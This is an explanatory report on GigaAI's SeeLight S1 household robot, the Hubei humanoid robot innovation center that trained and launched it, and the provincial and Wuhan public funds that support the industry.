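# Hubei's support for GigaAI's SeeLight S1 home robot, and ageing as a reason for building it

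## The robot, the company and the people who speak for it

On 20 May 2026 the Chinese artificial intelligence company GigaAI presented a household robot, SeeLight S1, in Optics Valley, a high-technology zone in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. The robot has two arms and a wheeled base, and GigaAI intends it to cook, clean and do laundry. According to tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots*, the company unveiled it with the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a Wuhan site where robots train and engineers collect data, and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance, a group of the province's robot and component firms. GigaAI also announced a trial of 100 robots in homes.

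National, provincial and city authorities all support the robotics industry, and people involved in the project give a social reason for building the robot as well as an industrial one. Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at the innovation center, pointed to a rapidly ageing society and the growing number of two-earner households, according to *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

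### The machine

GigaAI's promotional film follows a household through a day. In Chen and Liu's account, the robot makes the bed, warms bread in a microwave, cooks stir-fried tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the table. Once the residents have left for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and sanitises its hands with wet wipes before hanging out the laundry. Later it folds the dry clothes, straightens the sofa and tea table, feeds the fish and waters the plants. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* also lists chopping vegetables and opening curtains among the chores in the company's footage.

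A promotional film can show what a company wants its robot to do, but it is poor evidence of how often the robot succeeds. The chores shown are household tasks, and none of the scenes in these accounts involves personal care, such as helping someone to bathe, dress or move from bed to chair. The closest thing to care in the launch coverage is that the robot can chat with elderly people, according to ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1*.

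GigaAI has published little about the S1's hardware. Stuff, a South African technology site, looked for the robot on the company's website and found only the Maker H01, an "extremely similar-looking" model, with no figures for strength or weight. An unofficial directory, chipsilicon.pages.dev's *Maker H01*, gives that model two arms with seven degrees of freedom each (seven independent ways for the arm to move), a base that can drive in any direction and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The resemblance makes a shared design likely, but the figures may not apply to the S1, since motors, batteries and arms can change without making a robot look much different. GigaAI gave more detail about the two-legged Maker L01 when it launched that robot in August 2026, listing a weight of 42 kilograms, 31 joint motors and a 518 watt-hour battery, according to the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報)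 in *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026).

Plans for a successor suggest some of the S1's limits. Zhu Zheng, the GigaAI co-founder who runs the SeeLight brand, told the Global Times in June 2026 that a planned S2 would have a smaller chassis, longer battery life and arms with a wider operating range, so that it could work in compact kitchens and bathrooms and fetch objects from high places (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). The S1 presumably has difficulty with all of this, and small kitchens are common in Chinese flats.

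### Embodied AI, and a humanoid on wheels

GigaAI describes the S1 as an application of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in text and returns text, an embodied system takes in camera images and an instruction and has to return movements that suit the room at that moment. Ye Yun, vice-president for research and development at the company's Wuhan business, described this process to Chen and Liu as a closed loop of perception, comprehension and execution. If someone moves the furniture, the robot perceives the room again and adjusts what it does. Ye contrasted this with conventional devices that rely on fixed programs. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they illustrate what embodied AI is meant to do.

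Chinese manufacturers use "humanoid" for robots with a human-like upper body, including those with wheels instead of legs. ROBOTERA (2026), a Beijing firm, sells a "wheeled humanoid robot", the Q5, alongside a two-legged model, and an industry overview in a draft Hong Kong listing document, HKEXnews' *行業概覽*, lists wheeled humanoids among typical products. The usage is loose, and a promotional piece on GigaAI's fundraising by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界*, calls the S1 a "wheel-arm robot" in one passage and a "general-purpose humanoid robot" in another.

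Wheels are a sensible choice for a home robot. According to humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, they may make balancing simpler than it is on two legs, though the robot still has to coordinate its arms, understand the scene and behave safely near people. However, an ordinary wheeled base cannot climb stairs.

### The robot's names

SeeLight is the English name of the brand 拾光 (Shiguang), so Shiguang S1 and SeeLight S1 are the same robot. The Chinese name means roughly "to pick up light" and sounds the same as a common Chinese word for time. GigaAI explained the pun in a company text of August 2026, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), as a wish for every family to pick up the time it loses to housework. Xiaoguang, which appears in Shen and Du's article, is what users call the robot when giving it spoken commands.

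Reporters have had more trouble with the company's name. ProPakistani attributes the robot to a firm called GigaBrain. *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* (Dou, 2026), published by the financial news service Yicai, explains that GigaBrain is the AI model GigaAI developed to control its robots. *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów* (Kowal, 2026) names the maker as AgiBot, a different Chinese robotics company. Searching for "GigaAI" can also be confusing, since Stuff found several unrelated companies with that name.

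### GigaAI and Hubei Giga World Robot Co

Even accurate reports seem to disagree about who makes the robot. Dou describes GigaAI as Beijing-based, while eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) calls it Wuhan-based. Chen and Liu do not mention GigaAI and attribute the robot to Hubei Giga World Robot Co, of Wuhan.

GigaAI's Chinese name is 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie), which China Money Network's *China’s GigaAI Leads World Model AI Startups in Race to IPO* (2026) translates as Jijia Vision. "Shijie" written this way means a field of view, but it sounds the same as the Chinese word for "world", which probably explains the name "Giga World". An anonymous English summary of the launch, *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (2026), names the developer as Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics. That summary is a weak source on its own, but Chen and Liu's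 article also lists Zhu Zheng as co-founder and chief scientist of the Hubei firm, and Shen and Du's article gives Zhu the same roles at GigaAI.

Hubei Giga World Robot Co is most likely GigaAI's robot business in Wuhan. GigaAI may own all of it or share ownership with local investors, but none of these reports lists the shareholders. A stake held by the province or the city would tie the authorities to this robot far more closely than general help for the industry does.

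Registry changes at the Beijing company are better documented. In late 2025 GigaAI registered two new shareholders, one of them an investment partnership of Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, and its registered capital rose from about 1.99 million yuan to about 2.12 million, 香港商報 reported. Registered capital is the amount shareholders formally commit. Start-up investors usually pay far more than that for their shares, so these figures don't indicate how much money GigaAI has raised. By September 2026 the company had changed from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company named Beijing GigaAI Technology Co., Ltd. Gasgoo's *GigaAI Completes Joint-Stock Reform, IPO on the Agenda?* (2026) describes that conversion as mandatory before a company can sell shares to the public. Neither change shows how the Hubei firm is connected to the Beijing company.

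Dou, 智东西, 香港商報 and China Money Network all date GigaAI's founding to 2023, while humanoid.guide, relaying a Fast Company article, gives 2025. The earlier date is safer because it has more sources and fits the company's research record. 智东西 credits GigaAI with DriveDreamer, a system that generates driving scenes, and counts the DriveDreamer paper among the most influential at a 2024 computer vision conference. The 2025 date might come from Huawei's investment, which humanoid.guide mentions in the same sentence, or it might be the year the Hubei firm began. Without a registration date for that firm, both explanations are guesses.

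Home robots are only one part of GigaAI's business. The company also supplies driving simulation to car makers, and in June 2026 it agreed with Longsheng Technology, a car parts manufacturer in Wuxi, to place 1,000 of its Maker robots in industrial settings over three years. Dou reported that the S1 had received about 100 orders by then. 智东西 also lists the S1 with the equipment GigaAI built to gather training data for its models. GigaAI therefore has commercial reasons to put robots into homes whether or not the residents are old.

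### Huang Guan and Zhu Zheng

Dou, 香港商報 and China Money Network all name Huang Guan as GigaAI's founder and chief executive. English-language reports often mistakenly call Zhu Zheng the chief executive. Huang previously led work on visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for autonomous driving. 智东西 reports that he also has an engineering doctorate from Tsinghua University and earlier worked at the Chinese research laboratories of Microsoft and Samsung.

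Shen and Du give Zhu's full titles as co-founder, chief scientist and CEO of the SeeLight brand. The company's own text of August 2026 gives the same titles, and its Chinese wording shows that Shiguang (SeeLight) is a sub-brand of GigaAI. Writers who call Zhu the CEO of GigaAI have probably shortened "CEO of the SeeLight brand" to "CEO".

The two men tend to address different audiences. Huang's published remarks concern a stock market listing and what he calls physical AGI, a general-purpose AI that can act in the physical world. Zhu talks about the robot, such as what it can do and which households will receive it. His position gives him detailed knowledge of the machine and an interest in selling it. Ye Yun, who often explains the technology, is a partner in the Hubei firm and has a similar interest.

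Huang Quanzhou, who spoke about ageing, is a different person from Huang Guan. He works for the innovation center and is not a company spokesman, but his employer helped to present the robot, so he is hardly a neutral observer.

### Beijing, Hubei, Wuhan and Optics Valley

Several levels of government support the robot industry. The central government acts through bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and SASAC, the commission that supervises centrally owned state enterprises. *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily report, cites a joint notice that MIIT and SASAC issued in mid-2026 as an example of favourable policy for the industry. Below the central government are Hubei province, the city of Wuhan and, within Wuhan, the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, better known as Optics Valley, which has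 its own administration under the city. The address of another robot firm in the zone, Hubei Maxnova Technology (2026), lists the province, city and zone in the same order. Each level can back a company with its own money or premises, so "state-backed" doesn't specify which authority helped or how. In reports about policy, "Beijing" usually means the central government, but in "Beijing-based GigaAI" it means the city. The city has its own municipal government and hosts a humanoid robot centre that developed the Tien Kung 3.0 robot, described in the Beijing government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026).

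### The claim to be China's first

Much of the coverage presents the S1 as a first for China, but reports differ on what was first. According to Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid*, GigaAI says the robot is the country's first general-purpose household humanoid. Shen and Du, following the news site chinanews.com, call it the first general-purpose humanoid to enter real household settings on a trial basis. eWeek, citing Chinese media, describes the trial as the country's first large-scale test of a general-purpose household robot in real homes. 智东西 makes the broadest claim, calling the S1 the first in the world to enter real homes.

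If the claim is about design, an earlier robot, also called S1, counts against it. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Shows Superhuman Speed, Precision* reported that in 2024 the Shenzhen company Astribot showed its S1 peeling vegetables, opening a bottle and stacking cups. New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores* called it a "humanoid housebot" when the company officially launched it later that year. Like the SeeLight S1, it has wheels instead of legs, and Inspenet's *Craving a waffle?* describes it as a robot for work at home. GigaAI was not the first Chinese company to present a humanoid for housework, unless "general-purpose" excludes Astribot's robot.

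That word is hard to define. The Hong Kong listing document describes general-purpose humanoids as able to handle all kinds of tasks in production and daily life, and a film of a dozen or so chores cannot show that any robot can do this. Other companies attach "first" to narrower descriptions. MagicLab (2026), for instance, calls its Gen1 China's first general-purpose humanoid "to achieve multi-unit collaboration". Such claims can all be true at once because each company chooses the category in which it comes first.

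The version about trials is more substantial, since putting 100 robots into homes would go further than a launch video. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a home and when the robots arrived. Shen and Du report that the first 100 robots had entered household testing by early June 2026, but the demonstration they describe took place in a model apartment, and Zhu says in the same article that trials would open to real households in the third quarter. In its August text, GigaAI said that the S1 had started work in a residential community in Optics Valley, but did not say how many robots were involved or who lived there.

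## What the Hubei innovation center and industry alliance contribute

GigaAI launched the S1 with two partners, the innovation center and the industry alliance. The center has premises, staff and a measurable output, so outsiders can check its part in the project at least roughly. They have much less evidence of what the alliance did.

### How the center began and who owns it

On 29 March 2025 the Optics Valley administration signed a framework agreement with HEC Group and AgiBot. HEC works in electronic materials, biomedicine and health, and AgiBot was one of the first Chinese companies to mass-produce humanoid robots, according to China Daily's *OVC to establish humanoid robot innovation center* (2025). The agreement's two main projects were the innovation center, which the parties intended as a public, open and shared service platform, and a headquarters and production line for Optics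 Valley Dongzhi, a commercial robot maker. HEC and AgiBot had founded Dongzhi a month earlier with Lingchu Intelligence and a Peking University institute in Wuhan, according to the World Robot Conference's exhibitor profile, *Hubei Optics Valley Dongzhi Embodied Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd*.

Dongzhi's products include wheeled humanoids, and it has piloted an eldercare system in care institutions. This makes it a possible competitor to GigaAI, which relies on a center whose founding partners own part of Dongzhi.

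The center opened on 4 June 2025 in an Optics Valley business park. *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), from the overseas edition of People's Daily, reports that Hubei's Party committee and provincial government ordered its construction and that the company that runs it was founded on 3 September 2025. The provincial order is compatible with the March agreement if the province set the aim and Optics Valley found the partners and the premises. At least one employee seems to have started before either date. Zhu's photo report in Hubei Daily, *00后在“机器人幼儿园”带娃* (2025), says that Qu Qiongbin, a trainer born in 2003, joined "the company" in April 2025. One of the founding partners may have hired her first.

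Coverage of the center names its managers but not its shareholders. Li Zhengxiang is chairman, Liu Chuanhou is chief operating officer, and Huang Quanzhou runs operations. The center could belong mostly to the state, mostly to HEC and AgiBot, or to some mixture of them, and the word "Hubei" in its name doesn't show which. A similar company, the Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, has shareholders that include the industrial automation company Supcon and a technology arm of China Merchants, a centrally owned state group, according to National Business Daily's *浙江人形机器人变更为股份公司* (2026). That company recently dropped "innovation center" from its name and became a joint-stock company.

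The evidence that the province directs the center is better. In July 2025 the head of Hubei's trade promotion council described a timetable for the province's whole humanoid industry, with a start in one year, results in three and scale in five, according to CCPIT's *Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Chain Matchmaking Conference of the 3rd CISCE* (2025). The center has adopted the same timetable as its goal, according to its own profile, World Robot Conference's *Hubei Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center Co., Ltd*. The center is a company that carries out provincial policy, but it is premature to call it state-owned without a list of shareholders.

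### How the center records a robot's movements

Much of the center's work is recording people as they guide robots through ordinary tasks. Staff do this in full-size mock rooms, including a kitchen, bathroom, living room, pharmacy, milk tea shop and warehouse, according to Xinhua's *Experiencing tech-joy together with humanoid robots in China's Wuhan* (2026). They divide each scene into small jobs. The mock restaurant's dining area alone has more than 20, such as restocking the fridge, disinfecting tableware and putting chairs back in place. Trainers repeat each one many times.

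In the mock supermarket, a reporter for People's Daily watched a trainer stand behind a robot and steer it with a handheld controller, a method called teleoperation. The robot picked up an item and put it in a basket. Cameras on its wrists filmed the movement while the system logged the path of its hand joints. Two other trainers wore virtual reality headsets and acted out sweeping and tidying shelves, and motion-capture equipment turned their movements into data for a robot to imitate.

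The recordings then go to reviewers, who discard the useless ones and label the rest before engineers use them to train AI models. Zhao Zhilong, who teaches a robot to hand over a tray with two drinks, told Zhu that this one action takes a month of practice with several hundred repetitions a day. Even when a movement is performed well, a model needs a thousand or more recordings to learn it.

In December 2025 Zhu counted more than 30 trainers, more than 100 robots and 23 scenarios in over 7,000 square metres. In November 2026 Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reported 40 trainers and more than 20,000 usable items of data a day, in a training field of over 3,000 square metres. The center has probably not shrunk, because Zhu's figure covers the areas for movement training, data collection and practical applications, whereas People's Daily gives 3,100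 square metres for the third floor, where the mock scenes are. Hubei Daily's *湖北具身智能产业加速奔跑* (2026), also from November, puts the number of scenarios at nearly 30 and annual output at almost 25,000 hours of data.

At 20,000 items a day, the center would produce about 7.3 million a year if it worked every day. Spread over 25,000 hours, that is roughly 12 seconds an item, about the time it takes to pick something up and put it down. The 25,000 hours also come to 625 hours of usable recordings per trainer per year, or two and a half hours per working day, which is believable for a job with so many failed attempts.

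Reported figures for the center's annual capacity differ widely. In February 2026, Liu said it could collect over 1 million entries a year, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026). In June, Huang put the figure at more than 10 million. The center may have expanded or changed how it counts an entry. Hubei Daily also reports that the center produces about a twentieth of all such data collected in China, but gives no national total.

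These numbers don't show how much of the data comes from housework. Xinhua lists the home as one of five settings, along with industry, commerce, offices and laboratories. A recording of a robot picking up a bag of crisps in a shop may help the robot handle packets in a kitchen, but it will not teach the robot to clean a toilet.

### Customers, tests and visitors

The center uses its recordings for its own projects and also sells them. In January 2026 it sold several thousand hours of training data to AgiBot. People's Daily describes the sale as the first trade of humanoid training data between Chinese companies. At its current rate, the center would need a considerable part of a year to produce that much data. But AgiBot had signed the agreement that created the center, so the sale is weaker evidence of outside demand than a sale to an unconnected buyer would be.

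Robot companies can also rent space near the training halls. The center had 15 resident firms in June 2026 and 26 by November, when its incubator covered 12,000 square metres. Residents and visiting companies can try out early designs, debug machines and test them in the mock scenes. On 22 October the center published a list of practical challenges open to teams worldwide, with prizes of up to 500,000 yuan per task. Among the challenges, Hubei Daily mentions two Wuhan breakfast dishes, hot dry noodles and *sanxian doupi*, a stuffed pancake of rice and bean batter. Such a challenge could become a useful public test of household robots, especially if the center publishes the failures as well as the winners.

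The center also opened a training base in July 2026, with 11 Hubei universities and colleges as partners and more than 20 companies in an associated placement scheme, according to Yicai's *湖北成立具身智能人才培养基地* (2026). Vocational students spend two or three months learning to operate and maintain robots, and engineers can take courses of up to a year. Local technicians would be valuable to a company with robots in people's homes, because repairs require home visits.

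The center also hosts robot football, and schoolchildren play "Red Light, Green Light" with a robot there. Its showroom is a "7S store", a name adapted from the "4S" dealerships that sell and service cars in China. In February 2026 the store displayed 17 models priced from 7,999 to 700,000 yuan, and its sales, rentals and tours had brought in more than 600,000 yuan. The store's manager was Hu Longdan, whom Xinhua later quoted as a member of the center's staff. At the end of June, weeks after the S1's launch, Hu said robots were "still in their learning phase" and could enter households once the center had gathered enough data.

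### Touch data and identity codes

Cameras can show a robot where a cup is, but they show poorly how hard the robot is gripping it. In September 2025 the center, the alliance and the sensor company Wuhan Huaweike agreed to build a large collection of touch data. According to China Daily's *OVC launches first humanoid robot tactile training center* (2025), the project began with 10 environments, including homes, and thousands of objects such as drinks bottles and gauze. The partners planned to build a database first and bring it to the robot market by the end of the year.

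Zhu Qinmiao, the alliance's secretary-general, said the industry lacked touch data from varied settings and that companies used different standards for it. Huaweike makes electronic skin, a flexible material with pressure sensors, so a common standard would also suit its business. In November 2026 Hubei Daily listed the tactile center among the innovation center's achievements, but did not report how much data it had gathered or who was using it. The S1's launch coverage does not connect the robot to this project either.

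The center is also preparing to issue identity codes to robots. According to *Hubei spearheads humanoid robot "ID" registration* (Zhang, 2026), each code would have four parts, for the country, company, model and individual machine. The code would link to a file with the robot's manufacturer, hardware specifications, "intelligence level" and factory registration. Liu said the file would also record maintenance, joint wear, battery condition, accuracy and the settings where the robot had worked, throughout its working life. After a fault, investigators could use these records to find the cause and decide who was responsible, and a buyer of a used robot could look up its history.

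Much of this would be welcome for a household robot, because a family cannot inspect the joints of a machine that lifts pans of hot oil. But a record of where and how a robot works also contains information about someone's home, and Liu did not explain who would be able to read it.

The scheme was not yet running when Zhang described it in May 2026. The center had tested the codes and submitted a first group of companies and products to a standards committee of MIIT, the industry ministry. It could issue official numbers only after the committee published its standard. The first group included Dongzhi, Maxnova and HandX, a Wuhan company that makes robots and touch-sensing gloves. GigaAI was not among the companies named, but the list was incomplete.

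### The alliance and Hubei's supply chain

The alliance existed by 16 July 2025, when it signed cooperation agreements with the Zhejiang Robot Industry Association and other organisations at a conference in Beijing. Reports of its activities give neither a founding date nor a list of members. Other provinces have set up similar groups. Jiangsu launched one on 28 June 2025 at a ceremony its vice-governor attended, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu Embodied Intelligent Robotics Industry Alliance Launches* (2025).

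An alliance of this kind can introduce parts makers to robot makers, agree on common specifications and present the province's companies to buyers as a group. The provincial trade council organised such a group for the supply chain expo that included the Beijing conference, so the event illustrates what Hubei does for its robot firms better than what the alliance does. Seven Hubei robot makers brought 20 robots, and 14 parts makers brought 69 components, including sensors, bearings, chips and the gear units that slow a motor down and increase its turning force, according to *Humanoid Robots from Hubei Take Center Stage* (Liu, He and Lu, 2025). The manager of Weili Sensing, a six-month-old company, said it was exhibiting for the first time and hoped to find customers further along the chain.

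Hubei has more than 140 companies in the humanoid robot industry, over 10 of which make complete robots, and its supply chain covers 85% of core components, according to Hubei Daily. Officials and companies often claim that the province can supply most of a humanoid robot itself. The 85% figure probably means that at least one Hubei company offers a product in that share of component categories. It doesn't show that local parts make up 85% of a Hubei robot's cost, or that local robot makers choose them.

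A display in the center's exhibition hall suggests how broadly people use such terms. It labels the parts of a disassembled robot with the names of Hubei suppliers. Some already make the parts, but others are only potential suppliers that might move into robotics with government guidance, according to People's Daily.

HandX's general manager, Yuan Chao, made a more specific claim about one robot. He told the Chinese Academy of Sciences that local robot companies had supplied more than 80% of the hardware components in Yuanyou, a wheeled humanoid that HandX developed and that has worked as a guide in a Hubei hospital. A count of components may not show where the expensive ones come from. Core parts account for over 60% of a robot's cost, according to the chairman of Kofon, a Hubei company that makes joint modules.

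Hubei also has some capacity to assemble robots. Dongzhi built 300 in 2025 on what Hubei Daily's *人形机器人产业迈入量产时代* (2026) describes as the province's first assembly line for complete humanoids. Each had to walk and move for eight hours without a fault before leaving the factory. None of this establishes where the S1 comes from. The province's supply chain would look equally strong whether GigaAI bought local motors and had a local company assemble the robot, or brought most of it from elsewhere.

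### What "co-developed" means for SeeLight S1

eWeek wrote that GigaAI developed the S1 "alongside" the center and the alliance. Chinese reports make a smaller claim. People's Daily uses the verb 推出 (*tuichu*), to launch or bring out, for what GigaAI's Hubei company did jointly with the two organisations, and Hubei Daily reports only that the launch took place at the center. "Developed alongside" may have come from a loose translation of this wording.

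However, the center gave GigaAI practical help as well as lending its name to the launch. The main evidence is a statement by GigaAI's Ye Yun to People's Daily, though he was thanking a partner in an article about that partner. He said the center had opened its data collection and training areas to GigaAI, helped to debug real robots, supplied data and brought in supply-chain companies to work on problems. He also said GigaAI had run more than 100,000 tests in the center's mock homes.

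| Contribution to the S1 | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and publicity | Hubei Daily places the launch at the center, and Huang promoted the home trial to Chen and Liu | Little |
| A joint data factory | Gasgoo reports an agreement in October 2025, and Hubei Daily lists the factory as an achievement | How much of its data trained the S1 |
| Mock homes for testing | Ye's figure of more than 100,000 tests | Success rates, and what counted as a test |
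| Data and debugging | Ye's general description | Amounts, terms and price |
| Help from local suppliers | Ye's general description | Names of companies and parts |
| Design of the robot or its AI model | The phrase "developed alongside" | Any named engineer, component or patent |
| A separate contribution by the alliance | Its name on the launch | Any specific task |

The first three contributions are reasonably well documented, though only GigaAI has given a figure for the tests. The next two are plausible, but Ye is the only source for them. The last two are asserted without supporting evidence.

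The data factory is probably the most important of these. Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries* describes it as a combination of real and virtual data, driven by a world model, an AI system that generates or predicts what will happen in a scene. The center could supply recordings of real robots, and GigaAI could supply software to generate more data from them. If the 100,000 tests began with that agreement, they averaged about 400 a day until Ye gave the figure in June 2026. A few robots could do that many if each test was one short action, but not if each was an entire load of laundry.

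GigaAI also shipped its first Maker H01, a robot that closely resembles the S1, to the center around January 2026. Gasgoo describes this as the first delivery on orders from several customers, so the center was a customer as well as a development partner. Gasgoo's article gives no price or quantity, and the robot may have been equipment for the joint data factory. Either way, GigaAI gained a first user for a machine it had unveiled only two months before. If the H01 and the S1 share a design, recordings made on the H01 would also be particularly useful for the S1, because the arms and cameras would match.

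GigaAI's S1 is one of many projects at the center, and home robots do not appear to be the center's first priority. In November, its chairman, Li, recommended putting Hubei's robots to work in local factories first and collecting specialised data there, according to Hubei Daily. He also called for shared laboratories and better ways to exchange data.

### When one organisation has several roles

The center has bought or received GigaAI's robot, provided the rooms where GigaAI tests, helped present the S1 to the public and begun work on a register that could one day include it. These roles give the center several reasons to want the robot to succeed.

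Huang told Chen and Liu that the home trial was a key step from laboratories and factories to real households, and that it would help to popularise robots and work out a business model for maintenance. Publishing how often the S1 finished each task in the center's mock homes would be more useful, but a poor result would embarrass both the center and GigaAI.

A more serious problem is that the center would be in charge of the register that investigators consult after an accident, even if it was partly responsible for the accident. Suppose a robot spills boiling water on someone, and investigators have to work out from the logs whether the cause was a worn joint, bad maintenance or a mistake by the AI model. The center could share the blame if it had supplied some of the model's training data or tested the robot.

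Competing companies may also have concerns, since a company that tests an unfinished robot at the center would want to know who can see the results. AgiBot helped to found the center, buys its data and owns part of Dongzhi. AgiBot executive Peng Zhihui is a deputy chairman of the MIIT committee that will set the standard for robot identity codes, according to MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The ordinary members include Liu, the center's chief operating officer, and Li Miao, a Wuhan University professor who also chairs HandX, one of the first companies the center put forward for registration. These ties are not evidence of unfair treatment.

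There is still a good case for the arrangement. Few young companies could afford dozens of mock rooms, a hundred robots and 40 trainers, and it would be wasteful for each to build the same kitchen. A training center is also a sensible first customer for a new robot, since its staff operate robots all day and can report faults before families start using it. Combining these roles may be the quickest way to start a new industry in a province that wants results within three years.

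Other parts of China have taken a similar approach. Shanghai's national-level humanoid center signed agreements with technology companies and laboratories in July 2025 to build a network around its training ground, according to China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025). The MIIT committee also includes people from the Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Chengdu centers. Its 76 members come from rival companies, universities and research institutes, so any one center should find it difficult to write the rules in its own favour.

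These arguments are convincing reasons for the center to help companies build robots, but much weaker reasons for it to judge the finished products or keep accident records, because neither job requires mock kitchens or training data. MIIT could leave the training halls as they are and give the safety tests and accident records to an organisation that does not sell, train or promote robots.

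## Public money for humanoid robots in Hubei

Hubei has also set up an investment fund for humanoid robots, and Wuhan has promised a smaller fund, grants and early purchases. These schemes serve the whole industry, so they don't show that GigaAI has received anything. The best evidence of a direct financial tie is GigaAI's April 2026 funding round, in which one investor was probably a state-owned company from Wuhan.

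### How a government fund of funds works

A fund of funds invests mainly in other funds. Chinese governments use such funds, often called "mother funds" or "guidance funds", to draw private money into industries they want to develop.

A finance department or state-owned company commits money to the mother fund, sometimes alongside banks or brokerages. A professional manager then chooses smaller funds to invest in, and each of these must also raise money from other investors before it buys shares in companies. If a mother fund puts 300 million yuan into a robotics fund and private investors add 700 million, the robotics fund can buy 1 billion yuan of shares, although the government has supplied less than a third of the money. The investors get their money back, at a profit or a loss, when the fund sells its shares, often after a company has listed on a stock exchange. Many mother funds can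 also buy shares in companies directly.

Local governments usually want their money to benefit their own area, and commonly require the smaller fund to invest a set multiple of the government's contribution in local companies. A company from elsewhere can often qualify by moving its headquarters, building a factory or registering a subsidiary there. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told governments not to create funds for the purpose of attracting companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop their local quotas. It is unclear whether Hubei's humanoid fund has a local quota.

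If a company fails, its investors normally share the loss in proportion to what they put in, so the public bears part of it. The officials and managers who chose the company also risk blame for losing state assets, which can make them too cautious to back young firms. Wuhan therefore tolerates losses of up to 100% on a single seed or angel investment, the earliest stages of funding, according to *China's Wuhan Sets Up USD139 Million Humanoid Robot Fund* (Zhou, 2025). This protects the people who make the decision, but the public still bears its share of the loss. The tolerance applies to a single project, not to a whole fund. A fund with 20 equal investments could write one off completely and lose only 5% of its money.

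### The province's fund

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Industry Investment Fund has five contributors, according to the technology news site TechNode, which cites the company registry database Tianyancha. Judging by their names, three are investment vehicles of the zone, the city and the province: Wuhan Optics Valley Industrial Investment, the Wuhan Industry Development Fund and the Hubei Investment Guidance Fund. The other two, Changjiang Securities Innovation Investment and Changjiang Growth Capital, belong to the Wuhan brokerage Changjiang Securities. Changjiang Growth Capital also manages the fund. TechNode does not say how much each contributed.

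Reports differ on the fund's size. TechNode gives its registered capital as 5 billion yuan. Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect trade, gives a target of 10 billion yuan in its entry *China (Hubei Province): Launch of CNY 10 billion humanoid robot industry fund*, which dates the launch announcement to 6 July 2025. Both figures could be right, because a fund can register with the money its first backers have committed and raise the rest later. Backers can also pay in instalments, so the fund may not yet hold the full 5 billion.

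Neither figure shows how much money companies have received. No total for the fund's investments or list of the companies it has backed has been found. Some of the money may also go to companies that don't make robots, since Zhou describes the planned 10 billion yuan fund as covering both humanoid robots and artificial intelligence.

Global Trade Alert classifies the fund as a subsidy, in the form of capital injections and equity stakes. That is fair to the extent that the fund pays more than private investors would, waits longer for returns or accepts risks they refuse. If it pays the same price and expects the same return as they do, a company gains little that the market would not have offered. Wuhan's tolerance for total losses suggests that the city, at least, intends to take risks that private investors would not.

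### Wuhan's three-year plan

Wuhan announced its own action plan for humanoid robots in June 2025. The largest item was an investment fund of 1 billion yuan, intended partly to help robot companies list on a stock exchange. China Daily's *Wuhan unveils three-year plan for humanoid robot industry* (2025) describes this fund as part of the creation of the 10 billion yuan provincial fund, so adding the two could count the same money twice. The city also offered up to 60 million yuan for a joint laboratory, and planned robot zones and more than 10,000 square metres of space for new companies in Optics Valley and two other districts.

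Grants for individual projects are much smaller. An organisation that provides a place to test robots can claim 30% of its investment in the project, up to 1 million yuan. A robot maker that puts its machines to use can claim 20% of its research and development costs, also up to 1 million yuan. A grant of that size would help a small start-up but make little difference to GigaAI.

Early purchases could be worth more. Zhou reports that Wuhan can use public money to buy robots that have not yet reached the market, paying for research first and for the finished product later. This gives a company income before it has anything to sell, but it also commits the city to a machine before anyone knows how well it works, unless the contract lets the city withdraw after poor tests.

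Dong Danhong, director of Wuhan's science and technology bureau, named three kinds of setting that the city would open to robots under this plan: dangerous work such as handling hazardous materials, manufacturing, and public services including health care and education. Household robots were not a priority, although China Daily illustrated its report with a photograph of a humanoid doing household chores. A hospital or care home might qualify for a grant as a test site, but it is hard to see how an ordinary family would.

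### Progress since 2025

Zhou and China Daily report how much Wuhan planned to spend, but neither gives a 2027 target for the number of robots, companies or sales. The province's timetable calls for results in three years and is no more precise. Without clear targets, the best test is to compare the situation in June 2025 with later figures.

When Wuhan announced the plan, Optics Valley had five makers of complete robots and 13 core companies, according to China Daily. By November 2026, Hubei as a whole had more than 10 makers of complete robots and over 140 companies in the industry. Part of the difference is probably growth, but the later figures also cover a much larger area and may be based on a looser definition of the industry.

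In June 2025, China Daily reported that Optics Valley's supply chain covered 85% of 31 key components, or about 26 of them. Seventeen months later, Hubei Daily gave the same percentage for the whole province. The figure may not have risen because the remaining components are the hardest to make, or because officials kept repeating an old number.

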